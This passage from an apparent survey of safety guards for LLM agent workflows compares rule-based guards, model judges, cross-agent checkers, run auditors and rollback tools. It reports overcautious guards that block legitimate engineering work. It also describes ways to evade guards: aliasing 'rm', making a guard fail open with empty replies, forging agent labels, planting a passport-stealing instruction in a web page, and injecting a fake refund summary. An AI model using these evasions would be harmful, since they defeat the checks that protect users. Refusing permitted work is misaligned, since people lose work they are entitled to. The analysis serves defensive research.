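*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guard mainly for agents that write code and manage computers. The guard intercepts each proposed action and returns one of four verdicts. ALLOW and WARN let the action run, BLOCK stops it, and REVIEW passes the decision to a person or a second policy.

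The core of AgentTrust is a set of 170 rules, together with 42 patterns that pick out risky features. Before applying them, AgentTrust tries to undo any disguises in the command. For example, an attacker can store the delete command "rm" under the name "r" and then run "r", which defeats a search for the original command. AgentTrust substitutes the stored text back in, checks both versions and keeps the more severe verdict. It does this without running the command, which could be unsafe.

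AgentTrust also suggests safer alternatives for 37 kinds of risky action, such as giving a folder narrower access rights, but the suggestion doesn't change the verdict. Its session tracker checks for dangerous sequences of steps that may each seem harmless, such as reading a sensitive file, encoding it and sending it to an outside server. An optional model judge can review unclear cases.

The main result is 95.0% correct verdicts on 300 scenarios. Yang, the paper's only author, built and labelled the scenarios and also used them to develop the rules. Accuracy rose from 44.3% with an early set of 22 rules to 94.0% with 68 rules. The rules therefore improved on scenarios Yang already knew, but these results don't measure their accuracy on commands outside that set.

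Yang therefore built a second set of 630 scenarios after fixing the rules at version 0.4. When one of these exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. Yang discloses this and does not present the result as performance on unseen cases. For the same 630 scenarios, the paper reports 96.7% in the abstract and 95.4% in the comparison with other guards. The table uses the figures from the comparison. A false alarm here is any verdict other than ALLOW on a harmless action, and a missed attack is an ALLOW or WARN on an action the guard should block.

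| Guard | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simple text patterns | 37.9% | 0% | 85.2% |
| NeMo Guardrails with DeepSeek-V3 | 55.1% | 98.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge | 85.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| AgentTrust, rules plus judge | 90.5% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The model judge missed about 6 of the 344 dangerous actions and the rules missed 22, even though Yang describes the rules as better on every measure. The combined guard sent every action the rules hadn't blocked to the judge and kept the more severe of the two verdicts. It missed one dangerous action and raised about five more false alarms than the rules alone among 188 harmless actions.

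The combination seems to be less accurate overall mostly because it responds too strictly to actions that should have received a warning. By my arithmetic, false alarms and missed attacks account for only about ten of its sixty errors, and most of the rest must be these overly strict responses. They are a nuisance for a developer whose work stops, but they are very different from deleting a disk.

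In the table, NeMo Guardrails flagged nearly every harmless action, which Yang attributes to its being designed for chatbots. But it ran on DeepSeek-V3, which had a false-alarm rate of only 3.2% when Yang prompted it directly. Much of the difference may therefore come from the prompt Yang wrote for NeMo Guardrails, so this result isn't enough to judge the tool in general.

Yang also switched off individual parts. Without the step that undoes disguises, missed attacks rose from 6.4% to 15.7% on the 630 scenarios. Removing the session tracker changed nothing, but only because every scenario was a single action and the tracker needs a sequence. Yang did not test whether the tracker would catch a real theft carried out in several steps.

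AgentTrust would probably allow the passport email. Its rules mostly cover commands, cloud services and login secrets, and an ordinary email with a PDF attached may match none of them. In the standard design, an action that matches no rule gets ALLOW and never reaches the judge.

### SAFE_ToolGuard, and what happens when a guard breaks

SAFE_ToolGuard, the tool guard in AutoRAS, contains no rules. Its model may revise a call instead of rejecting it, which can let a task continue when a block would end it. For the passport email, a good revision would drop the email and list the documents. A bad one might keep the email but replace the address with an unreliable guess at the consulate's.

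The guard only returns text, so it can't block a call itself. Whether the email is sent depends on how the next step handles that text. The published code also has a separate field for the user's problem, which it fills with "Not provided" if the workflow doesn't supply one. The model then has to assess the passport email without the user's request, unless the planned call includes it.

A guard can also break if its model times out, returns an empty reply or answers in a form that the software can't read. It fails open if the action still goes ahead, and fails closed if the action stops. SAFE_ToolGuard fails open on an empty reply because its code returns the original text unchanged, so an unsafe plan reaches the next step looking exactly like an approved one. The code doesn't handle outright errors in the model call, so their effect depends on the surrounding software.

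Failing open keeps a workflow running, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is a poor answer to a quiz question. Yue and colleagues tested something close to that case. Their only attack on tool use was an instruction to pick an irrelevant tool, which they used only on a set of 24 programming tasks, alongside two other attacks, and no file could leak. If an agent can send a passport to a stranger, failing open is more dangerous because an attacker can succeed by making the guard fail as well as by fooling it. For example, a page might include text that reliably makes the guard's model return nothing.

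If a guard fails closed, an outage at the company that hosts the model stops every task. AgentTrust takes a middle course. If its judge is unreachable or the guard itself hits an error, it returns REVIEW, so the action waits for a person or a second policy. Yang wrote thirteen automated tests for this and related guarantees, a precaution that takes little work and that other developers could copy. When the guard is working normally, an action that matches no rule still gets ALLOW by default. Developers can change that default to REVIEW, but this causes many more interruptions.

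A guard can also fail by misreading a model's answer. SafeHarness uses the first of its three verdict words that appears in the opening line of the judge's reply. If the judge wrote "This is not safe" instead of the required single word, the software would read SAFE and let the call proceed. When diagnosing causes, it looks for the word INJECTION, so a reply of "no sign of injection" would block a harmless call. Such replies should be rare, but a parser that accepted only an exact answer and blocked everything else would prevent these misreadings.

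### Rules or model judges?

Rules are fast and predictable, and persuasive text on a web page can't sway them. Yang's rules took about 2 milliseconds per action, while the judge model took more than a second. A model's randomness is also hard to remove. Yang set the temperature to 0, which should make a model choose its most likely answer every time, but notes that the provider doesn't guarantee identical results.

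Judges are useful because nobody can foresee every unsafe action. A judge can flag an email as unrelated to a question about travel documents, even if no one has written a rule about passports. In the 630 scenarios, the judge missed about a quarter as many attacks as the rules did, even though Yang had already patched the rules for those scenarios. But the judge was also stricter than the rules with routine work when it lacked the relevant background, such as copying files to a test server. The comparison also doesn't test the main weakness of judges, which is that attackers can influence them with text, because each scenario was a single action without a hostile page or misleading reasoning around it.

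I think the evidence favours using both rules and a judge, with limits on what the judge may do. In Yang's combination, the judge can make a verdict stricter but never more lenient, so an attacker who fools it still can't override the rules. SafeHarness also lets its judge approve medium-risk calls. This prevents some harmless calls from being blocked, but it lets a suspicious call run if an attacker fools the judge.

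Restricting the judge in this way makes false alarms more common. In a pilot, Yang tried consulting the judge only when the rules had returned WARN or REVIEW. On the 300 scenarios, this kept about 80% of the reduction in missed attacks and about 30% of the added false alarms. But if no rule matches the passport email, the judge never reviews it, and the email goes out with the passport attached.

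## How do agents check one another's reasoning and answers?

The passport email gets past a tool guard because nothing in the call itself looks wrong. A second agent that researched the same trip might notice that no official page mentions sending a passport scan. Comparing agents this way doesn't require a list of forbidden actions, but it only works if the attacker hasn't already influenced the checker, which is hard to guarantee when agents read each other's messages.

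AutoRAS has three primitives for this job: SAFE_Hygiene, SAFE_Trajectory and SAFE_CrossAgent. Their descriptions differ a lot, but their code differs much less.

### SAFE_Hygiene: a second opinion

SAFE_Hygiene puts the query and the other agents' reasoning into one prompt, labelled "Input 1", "Input 2" and so on. The model should check the reasoning for poisoning and answer the query itself.

The model reads the other agents' conclusions before it gives its own, although Yue and colleagues call this "independent scrutiny". The code also adds one of those agents' answers to the prompt as the "original answer detected". It finds this answer by searching the text from the bottom up for a line containing only A, B, C or D, so if several agents have answered, it picks the last answer, even if that came from the compromised agent.

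A more independent version would use two model calls. The model would answer from the question alone in the first call, then compare its answer with the others in the second. This requires an extra call, but a hostile agent couldn't influence an answer the checker had already written. It would not help if the question itself contained the attack, so a filter would still have to run first.

### SAFE_Trajectory: an audit with a default answer

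SAFE_Trajectory receives the earlier outputs, labelled "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and its model should check whether evidence supports each of them.

As in SAFE_Hygiene, the code looks for an earlier answer letter, but here it adds an instruction to keep that answer "unless clearly wrong". AGT_REFINE, the ordinary AutoRAS step for polishing a draft, has almost the same instruction. This makes sense for polishing, because a model asked to reconsider may abandon a correct answer for no good reason, but it's a strange default for an audit. One of the attacks in *AutoRAS* orders an agent to give a "plausible but incorrect answer", which is by design not clearly wrong, so the instruction protects the attacker's answer as well as an honest one. An auditor could instead read the steps with the final letter removed and work out which answer they support.

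The anchor applies only to multiple-choice questions, because the code looks for just those four letters. The auditor gets no such hint on a programming task.

The chemistry log from the section on filters shows an earlier version of this audit. Three agents had answered D, the correct option, and so had the step that merged their answers. The audit rechecked all four options and found that only D was true, but it labeled the original answer "inconsistent" and recommended changing it to D. The final answer was still D, so the error did no harm. If the software had been set to restart the workflow whenever the audit flagged an inconsistency, it would have discarded a correct run.

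The input to this audit lists three sources: the cleaned question, the merged answer, and a worked answer labelled as coming from the audit step itself. It doesn't list the three agents that did the reasoning, so the audit had no steps to check and solved the problem again. A second attempt can still catch a wrong answer, but it doesn't audit the original reasoning.

### SAFE_CrossAgent: reconcile or abstain

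SAFE_CrossAgent receives several agents' answers and, if the workflow supplies it, the original problem. It is meant to ask for justifications where the answers differ, then decide conservatively or abstain.

The code makes one model call and never goes back to the agents, so any justification has to be in the text already. If an earlier step has reduced the answers to single letters, the model has no reasons to compare and can only count the letters or solve the problem itself.

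The code also does not implement abstention. It reads the model's reply from the last line upwards and returns the first line that consists of a single letter from A to D, or the whole reply if there is no such line. A model can write that it declines to answer, but the next step receives this in the same form as any other answer. If the model lists the disputed options on separate lines before declining, the code returns the last letter listed as the model's answer.

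A working version would need a separate field for the decision, with "abstain" as a permitted value, and a later step that acts on it. Yue and colleagues also score each task as correct or incorrect, so an abstention does no better on accuracy than a wrong answer. The conservative choice for the travel assistant is clearly not to send the passport, but it's hard to say what a conservative answer to a chemistry question would be.

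### Voting and debate assume honest mistakes

The code for SAFE_CrossAgent is nearly identical to the code for AGT_ENS, the AutoRAS step that merges answers to improve accuracy. The two steps differ in their prompts and in how they label the answers ("Agent" in one, "Answer/Analysis" in the other). Any defence the cross-agent step provides therefore has to come from its prompt, which should get the model to treat the answers differently.

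A vote counts each agent's answer once and picks the most common. This works if the agents make different mistakes, because they then rarely agree on a wrong answer. In a debate, agents read each other's arguments and may change their minds before voting. Both methods are designed to produce an answer and give every agent equal weight.

Hostile participants break these assumptions because they can agree on the same wrong answer. Suppose five agents research the trip to Brazil, and four read the thief's page. A majority vote would approve emailing the passport. A cross-agent check should find that the four answers rest on one page, that the fifth agent found no requirement to send a passport on the consulate's website, and that sending one is hard to undo. The check should then hold the email despite the four-to-one majority.

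If a workflow abstains whenever its agents disagree, one hostile agent can block all of its work by objecting every time. To prevent this, the check has to assess whether an objection has any support, and an attacker will try to influence that assessment.

*AutoRAS* includes voting and debate among its comparison systems. In the debate, six agents had up to two rounds of discussion followed by a majority vote, and three of the agents were attacked. With GPT-4o-mini, the attacks lowered the debate's average accuracy over four sets of tasks from 57.1% to 49.8%. A single model attacked directly fell from 58.0% to 50.4%, so on average the three debaters that weren't attacked did not help.

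Under attack, the debate still beat the single model on three of the four sets, by about two to six percentage points, but it was far behind on the 24 programming tasks. Voting over six step-by-step answers did better than debate, falling from 60.6% to 55.0%. This is a severe test because half the debaters were compromised, which left no honest majority. Debate might do better against a single bad agent.

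### Finding the bad agent from its messages

Another approach is to identify the compromised agent and stop the others from reading its messages. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small trained classifier instead of a prompt.

At the end of each round of discussion, G-Safeguard draws a graph in which the agents are points and the messages between them are links. It converts each agent's statements and the messages on each link into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A graph neural network, a model that works on connected data, updates each agent's numbers several times using the numbers of the agents that send it messages. A learned function then converts each agent's numbers into a probability that the agent is under attack. G-Safeguard uses these probabilities to flag agents, and deletes every link leading out of the flagged agents for the next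 round.

To train the classifier, Wang and colleagues built groups of agents connected in different ways and assigned some agents to spread misinformation, so they knew which ones to label as attackers. The table gives some of their results for agents connected in a chain, with the attack success rate at round 0, before false claims have had a chance to spread, and after three rounds.

| Model and attack | Round 0 | Round 3, no defence | Round 3, G-Safeguard |
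|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, injection on common-sense questions | 29.1% | 45.9% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool attack | 3.1% | 36.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, memory attack | 8.8% | 18.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o, injection on school maths | 14.2% | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tool attack | 50.0% | 69.6% | 60.8% |

With GPT-4o-mini, discussion made the attacks much more successful, and G-Safeguard brought the success rate back to about where it was before the discussion. This is to be expected, because cutting links stops an error from spreading but doesn't correct the agents that already have it. With Llama, half the tool attacks had succeeded before the discussion started, and G-Safeguard prevented only about half of the further increase.

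The classifier runs after a round has finished, when the neighbours have already read the bad message, and the cut takes effect in the next round. The cut therefore has no effect in a single-round workflow, which is the usual setting in *AutoRAS*.

G-Safeguard needs labelled examples of attacks. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, NeurIPS 2025) avoids this by training a network to reconstruct the agents' statements and connections from a compressed version. The software treats agents that the network reconstructs poorly as unusual, and removes the most unusual one from later rounds.

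This method treats unusual agents as wrong. That is reasonable early in an attack, but once the error has spread to most of the group, the honest agent is the unusual one. The paper's formula flags agents that score above a threshold, while its overview shows the software removing the highest-scoring agent. If the software removes one agent every round regardless of score, it also removes agents from a team in which none are compromised.

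PeerGuard (Fan and Li, 2025) uses the agents themselves to detect backdoors, in which a hidden trigger makes an agent give the attacker's chosen answer. Each agent checks the reasoning behind the others' answers for logical flaws. A backdoored agent may reason towards one answer and then state another, which an outside classifier could miss if the text otherwise looks normal. The method needs agents that show their reasoning, and it gives little protection against a backdoor that produces a coherent false argument as well as a false answer.

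### Auditing the whole run

Attackers can also spread an attack over time. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a shop's refunds. In the normal run, it issues two approved refunds and notes that a third order has already been refunded. In the attacked run, the software's response to the first refund includes an extra summary claiming that the third customer's earlier refund bounced. The agent checks the order, amount and payee against genuine records, finds that they match, and pays the customer $3,612.59 a second time. Its final report is otherwise complete and mentions the payment.

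A filter would pass the note about a failed payment because it is plausible and contains no command to ignore anything. A tool guard would allow the refund because it is for a real order and goes to the right person in the right amount. Only someone who compares the refund with the earlier steps can see that the reason for it came from a single unverified summary.

A trajectory guard is a model that makes this comparison by reading the sequence of steps. AgentDoG (2026), for example, diagnoses whether an agent's behaviour is safe in the context of its run. Such a guard can judge finished runs when testing agents, but by then the refund would have gone out. Liu and colleagues therefore ask the auditor for a verdict just before every action that changes something, sends information out or delivers a result. The auditor sees the initial instructions, all earlier messages, tool calls and results,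 and the pending action. It doesn't see the agent's private reasoning, because agent software records this inconsistently.

Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA) is an auditor that splits a pending action into parts and identifies which text supplied each part's value and which text led the agent to include it. In a refund example, genuine records supplied the amount and the payee, but the decision to pay came from an injected summary. PAA blocks an action if text that an attacker could have written had an unjustified effect on it and either steered the agent without support or contradicts other evidence. Ordinary code checks that each passage the auditor quotes appears in the record, so the auditor can't block an action based on an invented quotation.

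Liu and colleagues tested auditors on 479 successful attacks against the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each paired with a normal run of the same task. Using Claude Sonnet 5, PAA caught 86% of the actions that advanced an attack, for both agents. It wrongly blocked 6.0% of the other actions for Claude Code and 7.7% for Codex. ARGUS, an auditor that checks whether trusted information supports an action, used the same model and caught 44% of the attack actions for Claude Code and 47% for Codex. It wrongly blocked 32.5% and 15.8% of the other actions, respectively.

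PAA's designers also built the benchmark, although they fixed the labels before running any auditor. PAA's advantage was less clear with GPT-5.5, and the balance between caught attacks and wrong blocks depended on which agent PAA was auditing.

A guard that reads the whole run can still be inaccurate. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AgentDoG review every tool call on 82 long engineering assignments and reject those it considered unsafe. The agent completed 62.2% of the assignments when it used GPT-5.4 without the review, and performed markedly worse with it. The review made little difference when the agent used the weaker GPT-5.4 mini.

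These were ordinary assignments with no planned attack, so the review could prevent little harm but could often interrupt legitimate work. Engineering involves deleting files and changing settings, which can look dangerous to a guard trained to find risks. The high false-alarm rate of a related version, AgentDoG1.5-FG, in Ant Group's tests fits this explanation. But Zhuang and colleagues were testing a rival approach to reliability and may not have tuned the guard for engineering work.

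### Persuasion, shared blind spots and injected checkers

A wrong agent can persuade the others even without an attacker. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, three agents write a biography of the computer scientist David S. Johnson. One of them gives the wrong subject for his doctorate, and by the next round all three repeat it. In their model, the researchers assume that the number of agents in error never falls between rounds.

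Discussion among agents can also correct errors. In the G-Safeguard experiments with school maths, the attack success rate for GPT-4o fell from 14.2% to 10.8% over three rounds with no defence. Agents can redo a sum but can't calculate where someone studied, which may explain why discussion corrected some maths errors but spread biographical ones. This suggests giving the checker a way to look up facts, since another round of argument adds no new evidence.

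Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. In the chemistry log, the three agents had the same prompt and gave much the same reasons, each citing silver and lead compounds among the exceptions to option A. The audit repeated these examples. They were right here, but if the model had learned a false solubility rule, four agreeing answers would have been little better than one. Zhou and colleagues criticise majority voting because it treats agents as more independent than they are.

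The obvious way to reduce shared errors is to use different models for different agents, though models trained on similar text may still share some. Yue and colleagues tested four models, but all the agents in each run used the same one, so their results don't show whether mixing models would make a workflow more robust.

A checker, like a filter, can be fooled by the attack it is meant to detect. SAFE_CrossAgent pastes every agent's answer into its prompt, separated only by plain labels such as "Agent 2". A compromised agent could end its answer with the heading "Agent 4" and a few lines of agreement, and the prompt would then appear to include an answer from an agent that doesn't exist. One of the attacks in *AutoRAS* also includes an instruction for each agent to pass the hostile message to its neighbours, so a checker that repeats what it reads can spread the attack.

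Passing each answer in a separate field, or replacing any text that imitates a label, would prevent the forged label. Neither change stops a persuasive argument inside a properly marked answer. G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN are harder to manipulate with commands because they convert text into numbers and don't follow instructions. An attacker could still look for wording that resembles an honest agent's.

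This risk remains untested for auditors like PAA. Liu and colleagues treat the auditor as trusted and exclude attacks aimed at it, even though it reads the same injected text as the agent.

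## What should a workflow do once a check fires?

When a check fires, the user is still waiting for an answer. Suppose a check catches the passport scam on the page about travel to Brazil. Shutting down the assistant would protect the passport, but deleting the sentence that contains the scam would too, and the assistant could still use the rest of the page to answer the user's question. The options also depend on when the check fires, which may be when the page arrives, when the agent proposes the email, or after the email has been sent.

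| Response | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the task | Everything the agent hasn't touched yet | The rest of the task |
| Block one action | The work so far | The agent has to find another way, and may retry the same thing |
| Remove the cause and continue | Most of the task | Extra model calls, and the risk of removing something useful |
| Ask a person | The option of going ahead | Delay and the person's attention |
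| Restore an earlier state | Work from before the checkpoint | All later work, good or bad |
| Repair the harm | Later work that the harm didn't affect | Further actions, which can fail or be incomplete |

Stopping when a check fires can be unsafe because it can leave a task half done. For example, if the assistant has cancelled one flight and a check stops it before it books the replacement, the user has no flight.

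Blocking a single action avoids this only if the agent can work out what to do next. SafeHarness returns only a notice that it blocked the action, and Xiao and colleagues argue that this often derails the harmless part of a task. In their tests with a backdoor in the system prompt, SafeHarness let the hazardous action through in 5.2% of tasks, but the agent finished the harmless part in only 6.7%. Blocking can also reduce task completion when there is no attack. In Zhuang and colleagues' trial of AgentDoG, GPT-5.4 completed only 34.1% of its engineering tasks, little more than half its usual rate.

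Asking a person for approval works if the questions are rare. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed recorded agent runs to see how often a guard would have asked. The guard asks before actions that are hard to reverse and, once the agent has read something, before most actions that could send data out. It would have asked before the harmful action in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to one action, but also 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, about 1.6 times per run. A replay can't show whether people would have refused the harmful actions, and someone who approves harmless requests all day may stop reading them.

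Asking the approver better questions might help. *POLAR* (2026) describes a guard that works out which steps would reverse an action and shows them before anyone approves the action. For the passport email, there would be no such steps to show, and their absence would be a useful warning.

### Removing the cause and repairing the harm

In S³, a check that fires sends a recovery message along with its alert. In the published example, the message explains why the action is unsafe and which tool call or arguments to remove. It then tells the main agent to skip the hazardous step, without retrying or rewording it, and to continue with the harmless part of the user's request. For the passport page, that means deleting the instruction and going on to list the documents.

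Deletion is no use once the harm has happened. For those cases S³ follows a method called AIR, short for Agent Incident Response. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, borrowed the idea from computer security, where teams plan for detecting, containing and repairing a breach as well as preventing one. A developer writes rules in three parts, mostly in plain English. One of their examples reads roughly as follows:

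- **Trigger:** the agent has just run Python code.
- **Check:** a sensitive file now sits in an unprotected folder.
- **Remediate:** delete the copy, then confirm that no other sensitive file is exposed.

AIR then has the agent write a new rule to prevent a repeat. In the example, the new rule blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into user folders. The original incident involved a sensitive file, but the rule covers every file in those directories, so it would also block harmless copying. If a check fires by mistake, the resulting rule could keep blocking harmless actions long afterward.

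Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on coding agents, agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, and agents that operate a computer. AIR detected over 90% of incidents, and repaired the harm and prevented a repeat in over 95% of cases. But the team wrote the incident rules for these agents, so the results are weak evidence of how AIR would handle incidents that nobody foresaw.

After the repair, AIR ends the original task on the grounds that it is already compromised, while S³ tries to finish it. AIR also relies on the agent that caused the incident to notice and repair it, while S³ gives this job to the separate guard agent. The guard therefore needs the same tools as the main agent, including those for pouring water and switching on appliances, so an attacker who fools the guard may get it to use them.

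### How much recovery adds to blocking

Xiao and colleagues measured the value of recovery by comparing two versions of S³ that used the same checks. The complete version followed the recovery messages, while the reduced version only blocked what it detected. Each task combined a harmless chore with a hazardous one. The table gives the average number of calls to the guard per task and the safe completion rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent finished the harmless chore and the guard prevented the hazard.

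| Risk | Safe completion, blocking only | Safe completion, with recovery | Guard calls, blocking only | Guard calls, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 0% | 100% | 1.0 | 11.1 |
| Memory poisoning | 0% | 100% | 2.0 | 15.7 |
| Planning backdoor | 14.8% | 100% | 3.1 | 12.1 |
| Wrong tool call | 0% | 97.8% | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Accident during execution | 0% | 100% | 8.8 | 13.3 |
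| Injection in a tool result | 8.9% | 100% | 4.3 | 10.0 |

Blocking alone stopped every hazardous act for five of the six risks. The exception was accidents during execution, which the researchers simulated by altering the environment while a tool ran. Blocking stopped none of these, so the attack success rate was 100%. The guard detected every accident, but only after it had happened, too late to block it. With recovery the rate was 0%, so the researchers apparently count an accident as prevented if the guard cleans it up. That is reasonable for a puddle that can be mopped up, but water can permanently damage some appliances before the cleanup.

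The gap in safe completion is so large partly because the blocking version is crude. Under direct injection, it made one guard call per task and the agent never finished the chore, which suggests that the first block ended the run. The experiment therefore compares recovery with something close to stopping the task. An agent that received a clear refusal and could continue might do better.

Most of the eleven guard calls under direct injection were routine checks on a task that was still running, since the complete version sent only 1.0 to 1.5 recovery signals per task. Removing the advice about what to do after a check fires raised guard calls under the planning backdoor from 12.1 to 40.9 per task and recoveries from 1.0 to 7.8, because the agent kept returning to the hazardous act.

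Every task in this comparison contained a real hazard, so the comparison doesn't measure how much harm the recovery module would do after a false alarm. In that case, the module might remove a legitimate instruction or "repair" something that wasn't broken.

### Checkpoints and lost privileges in SafeHarness

The fourth layer of SafeHarness, Correct, restores an earlier state. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, it saved a checkpoint every three steps, containing the agent's files, the length of its history and its stored memory. Because the checkpoint includes memory, rolling back to it also removes any false record planted there since.

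When the judge attributes a tool call to an injection, the software blocks the call, restores the latest checkpoint and lowers the agent's tool ceiling by one tier. If the judge finds a call unsafe but doesn't attribute it to an injection, the software lowers the ceiling but leaves the files as they are. The agent regains one tier after five safe actions in a row, so an agent reduced to read-only tools needs twenty safe actions to regain all its tools.

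The blocked call never ran, so a rollback can only undo what the agent did between the checkpoint and that call. This helps if the attack began with smaller steps that passed the checks, such as copying the passport scan to a shared folder. It can also undo two steps of legitimate work. In the published pseudocode, the software saves any new checkpoint before it checks the call, so if it saves a checkpoint on the same step as the blocked call, the rollback undoes nothing.

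The log of a rollback doesn't show the layer repairing anything either. An attacker had inserted a false history in which the user had approved deletions in advance, and the agent tried to delete a system directory. SafeHarness protected the directory by blocking the command. It then diagnosed an injection and rolled back, but the log lists no earlier action that had changed a file.

The experiments did little to test other parts of the layer. The simplest agent was limited to five steps, too few for an attack followed by five safe actions, so it could hardly have regained a tier within a task. The tools were simulated, so the rollback never had to restore a real database. The comparison in which SafeHarness finished so few chores is inconclusive, because Xiao and colleagues describe where they applied its first three layers but not where they applied the fourth.

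### AgentRewind: restoring the files and the context

Zhuang and colleagues built AgentRewind for long engineering jobs that go wrong without any attacker, but their experiments are useful here because they separate restoring the workspace (the files the agent is working on) from restoring the context (the text the model receives at each step). *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes a similar distinction and points out that software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse changes to the outside world.

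AgentRewind saves the files and the context at every model call. An agent that is stuck can ask for a list of earlier checkpoints, choose one, and write a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the files and the context from that checkpoint and adds the note. It takes the results of the earlier steps from a log instead of running those steps again, so an email sent before the checkpoint isn't sent twice.

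In one assignment, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. The agent ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. A version of the agent that could only continue from there tried to recreate the malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Another version restarted from scratch after each failure, which restored the files but discarded the finished repairs, and it failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept the repairs and completed the assignment.

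Zhuang and colleagues then removed one component at a time, using GPT-5.4 on all 82 assignments.

| Version | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context restored, files left as they were | 43.9% |
| Files restored, context left as it was | 65.9% |
| Both restored, no note | 51.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rewinding. When the software restored only the context, the agent resumed with an outdated description of the files. Without the note, it had no record of its mistake and could easily repeat it. Restoring only the files gained less than four percentage points, probably because the abandoned reasoning was still in the context and influenced the agent.

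Even the full version often fails to rescue a run. In another experiment, two agents started from identical copies of 50 failed runs. The agent with AgentRewind recovered 30% of them, and the agent without it recovered 8%.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An email fails the last condition as soon as it arrives. The assistant could ask the thief to delete the passport scan, but restoring a checkpoint can't erase what the thief has already seen. In their draft ratings of 536 real tools, 203 do more than read, and 115 of those are in the most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These ratings are disputable. A reviewer working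 with AI suggestions agreed with only 75 of the 148 he rated, though he placed most of the others in a higher class.

Some actions can be compensated for, which means offsetting them with a second action, such as a refund after a wrong charge. Compensation can also fail. A restored agent may also repeat an earlier request. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), it may word the request slightly differently, so the server treats it as new. If AgentRewind returns to a point before a payment, the payment still stands, but the agent knows about it only from what it wrote in the note. A safer design keeps a separate log of outside effects and checks it before the agent acts again.

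Hostile text can also survive a rollback. If the agent reads the passport page at step two, the software saves a checkpoint at step three and a check fires at step four, the latest checkpoint was saved after the attack. SafeHarness's pseudocode restores the environment but doesn't show removing the hostile text from the agent's messages. AgentRewind cuts back the context, but an agent still misled by the page might write in its note that it must send the passport first. After an attack, the workflow should therefore return to a point before the hostile text arrived, and something other than the misled agent should write the note.

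Rollback is harder when the source of the problem is a memory that an attacker planted weeks ago, because the workflow would need to know which later decisions relied on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that the vast majority of systems don't record this, and calls rollback the rarest capability.

Finally, a false alarm that triggers a rollback can do more harm than one that blocks a single action, because the rollback can erase other people's work as well as the agent's. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that someone else had edited after the agent. Restoring the saved copy wiped out the later edits every time. Merging the versions kept those edits when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's changes, and left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped. A workflow could also save the current state before it rolls back,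 so that a person who spots the false alarm can reverse the rollback.

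## How are checks joined into chains, parallel branches and feedback loops?

A check can only protect the steps that come after it and use its output. If the travel assistant reads the passport page before a filter cleans it, the filter is too late, however accurate it is.

A workflow's topology is the pattern of connections between its steps. In a chain, each step passes its output to the next. Parallel branches work separately on the same input, and a later step combines their results. In a feedback loop, the result of one step changes how other steps behave the next time they run.

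### The grammar of AutoRAS

AutoRAS fixes the topology before a run starts by writing it as a sequence of symbols. Its vocabulary has five safety primitives, five symbols for solving tasks, and seven symbols that describe the connections.

| Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|
| BEG | Begins the sequence and appears exactly once |
| CTRL_SEQ | Links one item to the next, so that the second runs after the first |
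| CTRL_PAR_k | Packs k existing items into a group of parallel branches |
| CTRL_FORK_k | Makes k copies of one item and packs them into a group |
| SEP | Ends the sequence |

The number k is part of the symbol, so CTRL_FORK_3 makes three copies. Yue and colleagues don't list the values of k, but a vocabulary of seventeen leaves room for four PAR and FORK symbols in total.

A connecting symbol comes after the items it connects, as in reverse Polish notation, where "2 3 +" means 2 + 3. The compiler, which turns the sequence into a workflow, reads from left to right and keeps a stack, a list that it changes only at one end. It puts each working step, such as SAFE_Filter, on the stack. When it reads CTRL_SEQ, it takes off the last two items, links the earlier one to the later one, and puts the later one back.

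A small trained model writes the sequence one symbol at a time. It gives every symbol a score, and the compiler supplies a mask that rules out illegal choices. The probability of choosing symbol x is

P(x) = exp(ℓ(x) + m(x)) / Σ exp(ℓ(x′) + m(x′)),

where ℓ(x) is the score, m(x) is the mask, and the sum runs over all seventeen symbols. The mask is 0 for a legal symbol and minus infinity for an illegal one. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the model can never choose an illegal symbol.

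Suppose the sequence so far is BEG, SAFE_Filter. CTRL_SEQ is illegal here because it needs two items on the stack, which holds only one. If the only symbols were CTRL_SEQ, AGT_COT and SAFE_Trajectory, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model would choose CTRL_SEQ about 67% of the time without the mask. The mask reduces that to zero and raises the probability of AGT_COT from 24% to 73%.

Yue and colleagues write that the mask prevents dead ends, meaning sequences that the model can't finish legally. Their sequences have at most sixteen symbols, so the mask would also have to account for how much room is left. If only one more symbol fits, it must be SEP, and the stack must already hold a single finished workflow.

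A workflow can follow the published rules and still be badly designed. The rules don't prevent it from running SAFE_Filter after all the agents the filter should protect. They even seem to allow a workflow that ends with the filter, which would return a clean copy of the user's question instead of an answer, so the model has to learn from experience where a check is useful.

### Compiling one workflow

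The chemistry log from earlier sections records a filter, three parallel reasoners, an ensemble step that merges their answers, and a trajectory audit. It doesn't give the symbols that produced this workflow. The sequence below is therefore a reconstruction, using the paper's current names:

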